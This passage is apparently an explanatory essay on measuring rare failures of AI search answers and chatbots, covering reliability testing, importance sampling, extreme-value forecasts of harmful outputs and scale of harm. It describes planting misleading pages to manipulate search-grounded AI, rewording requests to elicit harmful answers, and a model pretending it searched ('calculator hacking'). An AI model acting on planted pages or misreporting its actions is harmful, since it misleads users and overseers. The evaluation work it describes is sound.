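Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The inequality relates missing mass, which is a share of what appears in real documents, to the hallucination rate, which is a share of what the model generates. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, makes this difference explicit in its notation.

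The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each document contains no errors and at most one fact. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones, that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real training data contains errors, which would probably make hallucinations more common.

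*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the exact bound is about 18%.

They also argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Further training can reduce hallucinations while making the model less well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point out that their result also supports looking facts up when a question comes in.

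The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished web-searching model. It doesn't cover the answer about eating rocks, because that error came from a web page and the theorem assumes perfect sources. It is most relevant when a search finds nothing useful and the model answers from memory. It explains why the model's memory is likely to be worst for facts that few people have written about, including many in data voids.

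### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

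Fixing faults during testing improves reliability more and more slowly as testing goes on. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

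Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a tester starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and it runs for t hours without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Approximately the same formula applies to queries, so after 10 million clean test queries, the chance of getting through the next billion without a failure is about 1%. A tester with good prior evidence could be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers' confidence in their methods usually rested on such evidence. They argued that better mathematics can't make up for a lack of observations. One alternative is to rely less on software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

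Driverless cars raise the same problem on public roads. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as their benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

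Measuring the death rate takes even longer than putting an upper bound on it. To estimate a rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 failures, however rare the failures are. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. For a system that fails once in a million queries, it would take about 96 million queries.

A larger fleet covers the miles much faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks what would take 100 cars more than 12 years. Kalra called widespread deployment "the true test", but that test takes place with the public on the road.

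### Checking the answers

Companies that answer queries already handle enormous numbers of them. At the earlier rough estimate of 78 million AI Overviews an hour, Google shows 3 million in a little over two minutes and 21 million in about 16 minutes. Testing on logged queries also removes most of the doubt about whether the test resembles actual use, because the queries are real. And a company can run a new model on old queries without showing anyone the answers, whereas a car has to be on the road to meet real traffic.

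The assumption that the system stays the same is harder to defend. Companies upgrade their models, and the web changes every day. A model that answers a question correctly in the test may get it wrong next week because someone has published a false page on the topic. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that reliability differs between users, which applies here because some people may ask far more void queries than others.

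The main bottleneck is deciding which answers are bad. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's output often takes much longer than running the program. If a person needs five minutes to check an answer, 3 million answers take 250,000 hours, or about a year of work for 125 people. Google could afford that once, but perhaps not for every new version. Five minutes would also be too short for many void queries, such as the one about Daejon Love's football career.

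Language models can check answers far more cheaply than people can, but they aren't accurate enough to measure very low failure rates without help. The automated verdicts in Xu and colleagues' audit were wrong 2% of the time. That was accurate enough to measure a failure rate of about 11%, but 2% is 20,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. If a model wrongly flagged 2% of 3 million good answers, people could recheck those 60,000 in about 5,000 hours, but they would have no similarly quick way to find the bad answers it had passed.

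Using a second model to catch the first one's mistakes works best if the two fail independently. In an experiment that both of the software papers cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for every version. Data voids are likely to cause the same problem for language models, since a second model that searches the web to check an answer may find the same bad page that the first one used.

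It therefore makes sense to have people check the void queries. Checking 1,000 answers at an hour each would take about half a person-year and would measure a 30% failure rate to within about three percentage points. But if all 1,000 answers were good, testers could use the rule of three to exclude only failure rates above 0.3%. To say anything about much lower rates, they would need far more answers, importance sampling, or a way to extrapolate beyond the failures they have seen.

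## Forecasting failures that testing has not reached

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one good answer is very weak evidence of a query's failure probability, the f(q) in the formula for expected harm.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a single answer can hide. They took 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email, and put them to five small language models whose developers had trained them to refuse. First they recorded one "greedy" answer to each request, which a model writes by always choosing the most probable next word. Then they collected 10,000 random answers to each request and had another language model judge which were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

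| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a rise from 5 requests to about 232. The model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000.

The 74% includes any request for which even one of 10,000 answers was harmful, so somebody who asks once may face a risk of just 0.01%. The figure is more relevant to a person who keeps asking, or to thousands of people who ask the same thing. It is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would have at least one flagged answer. The judge probably did better than that, since only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from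 Olmo-3-7B, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, and it still isn't enough to measure a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling reduces the compute needed by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between that model and the original.

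Let m(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and a(x) the probability that the altered model does. Researchers with access to both models can calculate these for any answer. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it isn't. With k answers from the altered model, the estimate is:

failure probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × m(x)/a(x)

Each answer x is weighted by m(x)/a(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model gives a certain bad answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a bad answer. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every bad answer that the original can.

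Suppose a model gives two different bad answers to a query, A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002, so its failure probability is 0.0001. The altered model gives each 10% of the time. Of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 100 are A and 100 are B. Each A has a weight of 0.0008 and each B has a weight of 0.0002, so the weighted total is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure probability. A thousand answers from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no bad answers.

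The estimate can be badly wrong if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original also gives a third bad answer, C, with probability 0.0001, which doubles its failure probability to 0.0002, but the altered model gives C with probability only 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 answers almost certainly won't contain C, and the estimate will be half the true value. If C appears once, it has a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 0.01, which is 50 times too high.

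Angell and colleagues therefore kept their altered models close to the originals. They adjusted each model's internal workings to make harmful answers more likely, choosing the amount of adjustment they expected to give the most precise estimates. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

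The study also estimated how often two of the models would flatter a user or make things up in response to innocent questions. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. In one answer Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it could find no reliable information, and in another it supplied a Latin name and a habitat. This part of the study is closest to data voids, because there is nothing true to find and the model sometimes invents something. But the models couldn't search the web, and there were only 20 questions for each kind of failure.

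The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Google could apply it to Gemini, but outside researchers couldn't.

### Rare answers and rare queries

Importance sampling can also help when the query is rare. A model may give a bad answer every time somebody asks a certain question, but hardly anyone asks it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addressed a simplified version of this problem. The models it studied always chose the most probable next word or word fragment, so all the randomness came from the input.

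Wu and Hilton built inputs at random from pieces of text, such as English words or strings of computer code, and asked how often a tiny model would produce a particular next word. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these by running the model on more than 4 billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that triggered the chosen word, gave the most accurate estimates. The alternative was to fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolate to the level at which the word would appear. This was less accurate, though still better than plain random sampling. Its advantage is that it works even when no triggering input is found, whereas a search would then give an estimate of zero.

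Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest words the search often did produce zero. They proposed reaching the rare event in stages. An event with a one-in-a-million chance might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened, and one-in-ten chances are easy to measure. Their method was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse before choosing a method.

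Physicists have developed similar tools. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write one that was very hard to read. They repeatedly cut off the end of a story, had the model write a new ending, and favored endings that made the text more unusual, then corrected their estimate for this bias. Unlike Wu and Hilton, they looked at whole answers, but for one prompt at a time.

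Data voids mostly resemble the problem that Wu and Hilton studied, since the query is rare and the bad answer may be predictable. But their importance sampling needs a formula for the probability of every input, and nobody can write one for what people will type into Google tomorrow, as they can for random strings. Parulekar and Liu's method can work from a sample of inputs instead, but the sample still has to represent what people will ask.

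### The same request in different words

Accurately measuring how often a model fails on one query doesn't reveal much about similar queries. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 19% chance for the worst rewording, which asked nearly the same thing.

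Choosing the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect, since some estimates will be too high by chance. But the rewordings also mattered in ordinary sampling. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

A system with a billion users will receive far more wordings than anyone can test, so the company needs a forecast for queries outside its test. Angell and colleagues tried this with their 7,725 rewordings. They used 30% of them to predict how bad the worst of the rest would be. If a share S of queries has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is:

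1 − (1 − S)^n

The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. A random split puts versions of almost every request in both groups, so it tests new wordings more than new subjects. The formula also can't account for what the testers haven't seen. If no test query exceeds the threshold, the estimate of S is zero, and so is the forecast for any number of users.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

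*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures that testing has not reached. Even if every test query has a low probability of failure, some are more likely to fail than others, and the highest probabilities follow a pattern that researchers can extrapolate with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

They convert each query's failure probability p, which they call its elicitation probability, into a score:

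score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for one in a million to −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Having no upper limit is useful because a straight line through the probabilities themselves could eventually predict a value above 100%.

The next step is to ask how the share of queries above a given score shrinks as the score rises. When researchers take the maximum of a large random sample, its distribution usually approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever distribution the sample came from. Jones and colleagues assume that it approaches the Gumbel distribution. In that case, for constants μ and β, the share of queries scoring above s has the same form in the upper tail as the Gumbel's own:

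share above s = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β))

At high scores, the inner term e^(−(s − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε when ε is tiny, the share is close to e^(−(s − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in s. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

score exceeded by one query in n ≈ μ + β × log n

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the worst query's score. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst queries in a test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

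Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a score above −2 and one in 1,000 has a score above −1.5. The line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase:

| One query in | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

The worst query in the test failed about 1% of the time, but the line predicts that the worst of a million queries will fail more than a third of the time.

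The theory explains why the tail is straight if the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, but not why the maximum should follow one. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with language model training, where a similar logarithm of the model's errors falls in a roughly straight line as training increases. The main support for the Gumbel assumption is that it works in their experiments.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

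The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that each of several Claude models would respond to a query with one specific harmful sentence. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability for any query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000.

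The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The baseline also gave false reassurance more often, with forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-based forecast.

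An average error of a factor of 50 is surprisingly large when most forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same cases, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of those misses may not matter in practice, because the true probabilities were mostly tiny, and a forecast of one in a billion is reassuring even if the truth is one in a trillion. In larger tests, with 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16 to 32.

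In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful information. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of them were right about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

For a system with a billion users, the number of bad queries is more useful than the failure probability of the worst one, which is probably close to 100% already. The same line can give an estimate of that number. In the example above, a failure probability of 50% corresponds to a score of about 0.37, and the line puts about one query in 5.4 million at or above that score. A billion different queries would include about 185 that fail at least half the time. Jones and colleagues also tested such forecasts, and their average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude,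 compared with more than 3 for the baseline.

Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. The experiments covered at most three, because checking a forecast over a wider range would have required millions or billions of queries.

### Rare kinds of query

All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a test may by chance contain none of the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of query that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million queries would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

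Jones and colleagues' forecast can be wrong for three main reasons. Chance affects which queries are the ten worst, and with the usual fitting method this tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The tail may curve away from the fitted line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of query, the forecast is too low, because the line describes only the other kinds.

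Schwarzer and Niekum then applied the method to real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts put the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts about 60 times too low.

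This looks worse than Jones and colleagues' results, in which only about a third of the forecasts were too low. One likely reason is that they had a language model write all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real prompts. Search queries about data voids would be at least as varied as the WildChat prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But retraining can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without their usual safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, and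 nobody has those for a void that doesn't exist yet.

### Failures that happen every time

These methods measure different parts of the risk:

| Work | What it estimates | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | How often one query gets a bad answer | The query, and any web pages the model reads |
| Wu and Hilton | How often random inputs trigger a certain output | A formula for how likely each input is |
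| Jones and colleagues | How bad the worst queries will be in a larger set | That the larger set resembles the test |

None of them measures severity.

Angell and colleagues' method works best when a model usually behaves well but occasionally slips. A data void can cause a more regular kind of failure. Suppose a search returns a misleading page with probability r, the model repeats the page's claim with probability b, and it gives a bad answer with probability c when the search doesn't return the page. Then:

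failure probability = r × b + (1 − r) × c

If r is 90%, b is 80% and c is 1%, the query fails about 72% of the time. Five independent attempts would all miss the problem only about once in 600 cases, so testers don't need importance sampling, but it is hard to know that this query needs checking.

Altering the model also changes only b and c, because r depends on the search engine and on what people have published. In the planted-page experiment by Guerra and colleagues, how easily search engines could find a page made a great difference, and no amount of sampling from the language model would have measured that.

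A small number of void queries with high failure probabilities can easily do more harm than a large number with low ones. If a million different void queries are each asked once, and 1% of them fail 70% of the time, that 1% produces about 7,000 bad answers. If the other 99% fail once in 10,000 times, they produce about 99. A company that wanted to reduce these failures would do better to test many void queries a few times each than to measure a few very precisely.

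Importance sampling would still help with voids where the search finds nothing relevant and the model only occasionally invents an answer, as with the tree octopus. It could also help with a dangerous claim that the model nearly always recognizes as false, if enough people ask about it for rare errors to matter.

### Queries that suddenly become common

The assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution is especially doubtful for data voids, because how often people ask a query and how likely the model is to fail on it can both change overnight.

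Suppose one person a month asks Google how many rocks to eat, and the answer is bad 60% of the time. That is about seven bad answers a year. Then a screenshot goes viral and 500,000 people try the search in a week. If Google doesn't change the answer, about 300,000 of them get the bad one. Neither the model nor the web page has changed, but a test based on the previous month's traffic would have given the query almost no weight.

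The harm may grow much less than the number of bad answers does. People who search after seeing the screenshot mostly want to see the mistake for themselves and are unlikely to follow the advice to eat rocks. Journalists also write about the episode, which adds better pages on a topic that had few, and the company has a strong incentive to act quickly.

Manipulation is more worrying because the same people can raise both a query's failure probability and how often people search for it. They can publish a misleading page and then post messages telling people to search for the query. If the page raises the failure probability from 1% to 50% and the messages raise weekly searches from 10 to 10,000, the expected number of bad answers rises from one every ten weeks to 5,000 a week. People who follow these messages are also more likely to believe the answer than people who try the query for amusement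 after seeing a screenshot.

Jones and colleagues didn't test how well their forecasts hold up when the queries change, and they note that adversaries may adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases if the deployment is large enough. Wu and Hilton cited changes in the queries as one of their main reasons for studying rare outputs, because inputs that are extremely rare in training may become much more common in use.

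New voids could still appear at a fairly steady overall rate, even if nobody can predict individual ones. A company could count the bad answers from newly popular void queries each week and use extreme value theory to forecast the worst week of the coming year, much as engineers use past annual floods to estimate a river's worst flood in a century. This forecast would account for new voids, but after two years it would rest on only about 100 data points, and it would be unreliable if manipulators changed their tactics or the company changed its product.

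### What live monitoring could add

OpenAI has tested its forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They counted the failures in the new replies, then used the same procedure on live traffic after the release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series.

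The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each of 20 kinds of failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was differences between the simulation and the live system. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

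This is some evidence that changes in what people ask don't ruin a forecast, at least for failures common enough to measure. It is weak evidence about data voids, because most of the failures studied were forbidden content or dishonest behavior, not false answers on obscure subjects. Williams and colleagues also warn that world events can change the mix of conversations.

Replaying old queries through a web-searching model also requires choosing which web pages to use. Saved copies would show how the new model handles the material the old one saw, while a fresh search would show how it handles the current web. A company could do both, and if only the fresh search led to bad answers, it would know that the cause was a change in the web rather than in the model.

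Repeating such tests after release would also make sense. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during a model's time in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A company could run the same few thousand void queries every day and look for answers that start to depend on a newly published page. It could also watch for newly popular queries that still return few reliable pages, and test those first. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability seen so far in live use and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

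A fast response can prevent many bad answers in these cases. If people make a void query 50,000 times an hour and 40% of the answers are bad, a company that reacts within an hour allows about 20,000 bad answers, while one that takes six hours allows 120,000. Monitoring can't prevent the first bad answers, because it can detect a rise in searches only after the rise has begun.

Alarms would help much less when somebody looks up a new boyfriend's name, because a handful of searches for one name wouldn't trigger them. The company would have to find the bad answer by sampling rare queries at random or wait for someone to report it.

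## Does the number of users change the weight of a failure

A woman who gets a false answer about a new boyfriend can lose her savings whether the search engine has a thousand users or a billion. But AI Overviews alarm many people because the audience is so large. David Bader, director of the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the number to worry about is "not the accuracy rate, it is the scale".

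The case against this view is short. Suppose a service gives N answers. Each brings an average benefit b compared with what the user would have found otherwise, and each fails with probability p and does harm h when it fails. The net value of the service is:

N × (b − p × h)

N is always positive and multiplies benefit and harm alike, so it changes the size of the net result but never its sign. If b is 0.1, h is 10 and p is 0.5%, each answer has an average net benefit of 0.05 units. A thousand answers then have a net benefit of 50 units, and a billion have a net benefit of 50 million. If p is 2%, each answer does an average of 0.1 units of net harm, and the service is a bad idea at any size. Splitting it into a thousand smaller services with the same b, p and h wouldn't reduce the total harm.

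The argument assumes that harms simply add up, that b, p and h stay the same as N grows, and that the only decision is whether to run the service. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, so anyone who thinks the number of users matters has to reject at least one of them.

### Elections and outbreaks

Some harms grow faster than the number of people misled. Elections are the usual example, because the winner changes only if enough voters are misled.

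Elections are a weaker example of disproportionate harm than they seem, because nobody knows the margin in advance. If every result from a million-vote win for one side to a million-vote win for the other is equally likely, false answers that move the margin by 1,000 votes have a 0.05% chance of changing the winner, and false answers that move it by 100,000 have a 5% chance. The expected harm is therefore still proportional to the number of votes moved. It grows faster mainly when one side is well ahead, because then only a large shift has any real chance of changing the winner.

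Outbreaks are a better example. Take an invented disease that each infected person would pass to four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine that always works. If a share v of people are vaccinated, each case infects 4 × (1 − v) others on average. Call this number R. While R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case eventually dies out, after 1/(1 − R) cases on average:

| Share vaccinated | New infections per case | Average outbreak |
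|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 5 cases |
| 78% | 0.88 | 8.3 cases |
| 76% | 0.96 | 25 cases |

If false answers persuade 2% of the population to skip the vaccine, the average outbreak grows by 3.3 cases. If a service with twice as many users persuades 4%, the average outbreak grows by 20 cases, six times as much. If vaccination coverage falls below 75%, the disease can spread through the whole population. Doubling the users only doubles the service's benefits, so a service that does more good than harm at one size could be harmful on balance at a larger one.

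This breaks the formula, but the comparison with small services still holds. The outbreak depends on how many people skip the vaccine, so a thousand small services that together persuaded 4% of the population to skip it would cause the same outbreak. Outbreaks also give little reason to worry about rare queries in particular, because a false answer that reaches three people a year won't start an epidemic, while one about a popular vaccine might. The exceptions are rare queries that suddenly become common through breaking news or a search directive.

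An analyst can account for all of this when calculating expected harm by using the real relationship between the number of people misled and the damage. Harms that grow faster than that number are therefore a reason to calculate carefully, but they don't show that a failure should count for more than its expected harm.

### One answer for everybody

Failures may also be worse when people all rely on the same system, because they all get the same wrong answer. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

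*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents a simple model in which two firms hire from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, so each firm has a reason to use it. But if both do, they share its mistakes, and neither has an independent judgment that might pick out a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low. The average quality of the people hired can then be lower than if both firms had kept their less accurate evaluators.

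The loss from monoculture may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most a hiring market can lose when firms follow advice in their own interest. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in such markets, and leaves the question open for other models.

The hiring result applies only partly to search. Firms compete for candidates, so once one firm hires somebody, the other has to choose from those who are left. Two people who search for the same thing don't compete for the answer, but they can still lose the benefit of a second opinion. If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and fail independently, a person who consults both gets two wrong answers only 1% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and the second answer makes the person more confident in the mistake.

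Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring shared failures by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, three independent systems that each fail 10% of the time would all fail the same person 0.1% of the time. If three such systems all fail the same person 2% of the time, the ratio is 20. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably had more failures in common. The results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

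So a thousand small services would do less harm than one large one if their failures were independent and people compared their answers. But data voids make independence unlikely. In the planted-page experiment by Guerra and colleagues, some voids were much easier to exploit than others. Small services also read the same web, often through one of a few search indexes, and many rent their language models from the same few companies. If they all find the same satirical article, they do nearly as much harm together as one large service would.

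Large systems aren't perfectly uniform either. Google can give both a right and a wrong answer to the same query within seconds. More people can notice a shared mistake, though, and a single correction fixes it for everyone.

### One accident or a hundred

Even if nobody seeks a second opinion, shared failures change how harm is distributed over time. Suppose a thousand people ask the same question. If they all use one system that has a 10% chance of settling on a wrong answer, either all of them get the wrong answer or none do. If they use a thousand independent services with the same failure rate, about 100 get a wrong answer. The expected number is 100 in both cases, so anyone who prefers the second has to think that one large failure is worse than many small ones that add up to the same harm.

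Engineers and regulators of chemical plants, dams and nuclear power plants have argued about this for decades. They often use frequency–number curves, which show how often a plant is expected to have an accident that kills at least a given number of people. A regulator draws a line on the same chart and objects to plants whose curves go above it.

A steeper line means stricter limits on large accidents relative to small ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident with at least 50 deaths as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. Assessors usually extend this to other sizes so that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. For many years the Dutch guideline for hazardous sites was much stricter about large accidents, requiring one with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. It allowed an accident with at least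 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with at least 100 deaths only once in 10 million years.

Some analysts expressed the same idea with a formula in which the social cost of an accident is the number of deaths raised to a power α. If α is 1, one accident that kills a hundred people is as bad as a hundred accidents that kill one each. If α is 1.5, the large accident counts as 1,000 and the hundred small ones count as 100 in total. A regulator who took this literally would accept almost a thousand separate deaths to prevent one accident that killed a hundred people.

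In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no function of the number of deaths can adequately describe what an accident does to society, whatever the value of α. People treat an accident as a signal of what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may have little wider effect if everyone understands the cause, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology may cause great alarm because it suggests that the experts don't have it under control. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. Slovic and his colleagues recommended that analysts work out the consequences of an accident instead of applying an exponent.

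This seems right for AI answers too. If a thousand simultaneous failures overwhelm a hospital or make people stop trusting a health service, the estimate of severity should include those further harms. The signal also matters, mainly as evidence. The answer about eating rocks did almost no damage, but it suggested that Google's system would repeat other jokes as fact. A company should respond by raising its estimate of the failure rate, but it doesn't need to count the original failure more heavily.

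The debate also has limited relevance to large services, because the frequency–number curve is based on the number of people killed in one accident, not the number of customers a company has. If a service gives 300,000 unrelated wrong answers a day, those errors are more like a country's car crashes than a plane crash. Their daily total is large and very steady, and someone who is especially averse to catastrophes has no special reason to object to them. The exception is a false answer that reaches many people at once, which is more likely on a popular query than on a rare one.

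### Bigger audiences and manipulators

The argument that scale doesn't matter also assumes that the failure rate stays the same as a service grows, but manipulators could raise it. Suppose it costs $1,000 to publish misleading pages about a supplement and get search engines to find them, and each person misled brings in $20. The scheme is profitable only if it misleads more than 50 people. Nobody would bother to attack a service on which five people a year ask about supplements, but the scheme could easily be profitable on a service with a billion users.

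If the failure rate p rises with the number of users N, growth can turn a net benefit into a net harm. With the earlier values of b and h, the service breaks even at a failure rate of 1%. A small service that failed 0.5% of the time would be beneficial overall, but it would become harmful overall if its popularity attracted enough manipulation to raise the rate to 1.2%.

Manipulators plausibly target the services with the largest audiences. Companies exist to improve websites' positions on Google, and few people care how they rank on its smaller rivals. But a large service also has more money for defense and more attacks to learn from, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than a small service's. No study described so far measures how the failure rate changes with audience size. Attacks on a large service can also affect small ones, because other search engines can find a page written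 to fool Google. In that case p depends on the total audience for AI answers, and breaking up a large company would provide little protection.

Some manipulators don't need a large audience. In the fraud Daejon Love is accused of, a false answer only had to reach the next person who looked up his name. It helped that most people would use Google to do that, but another 500 million users would have made no difference to him.

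### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) clearly shows how a small share becomes a large number. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania.

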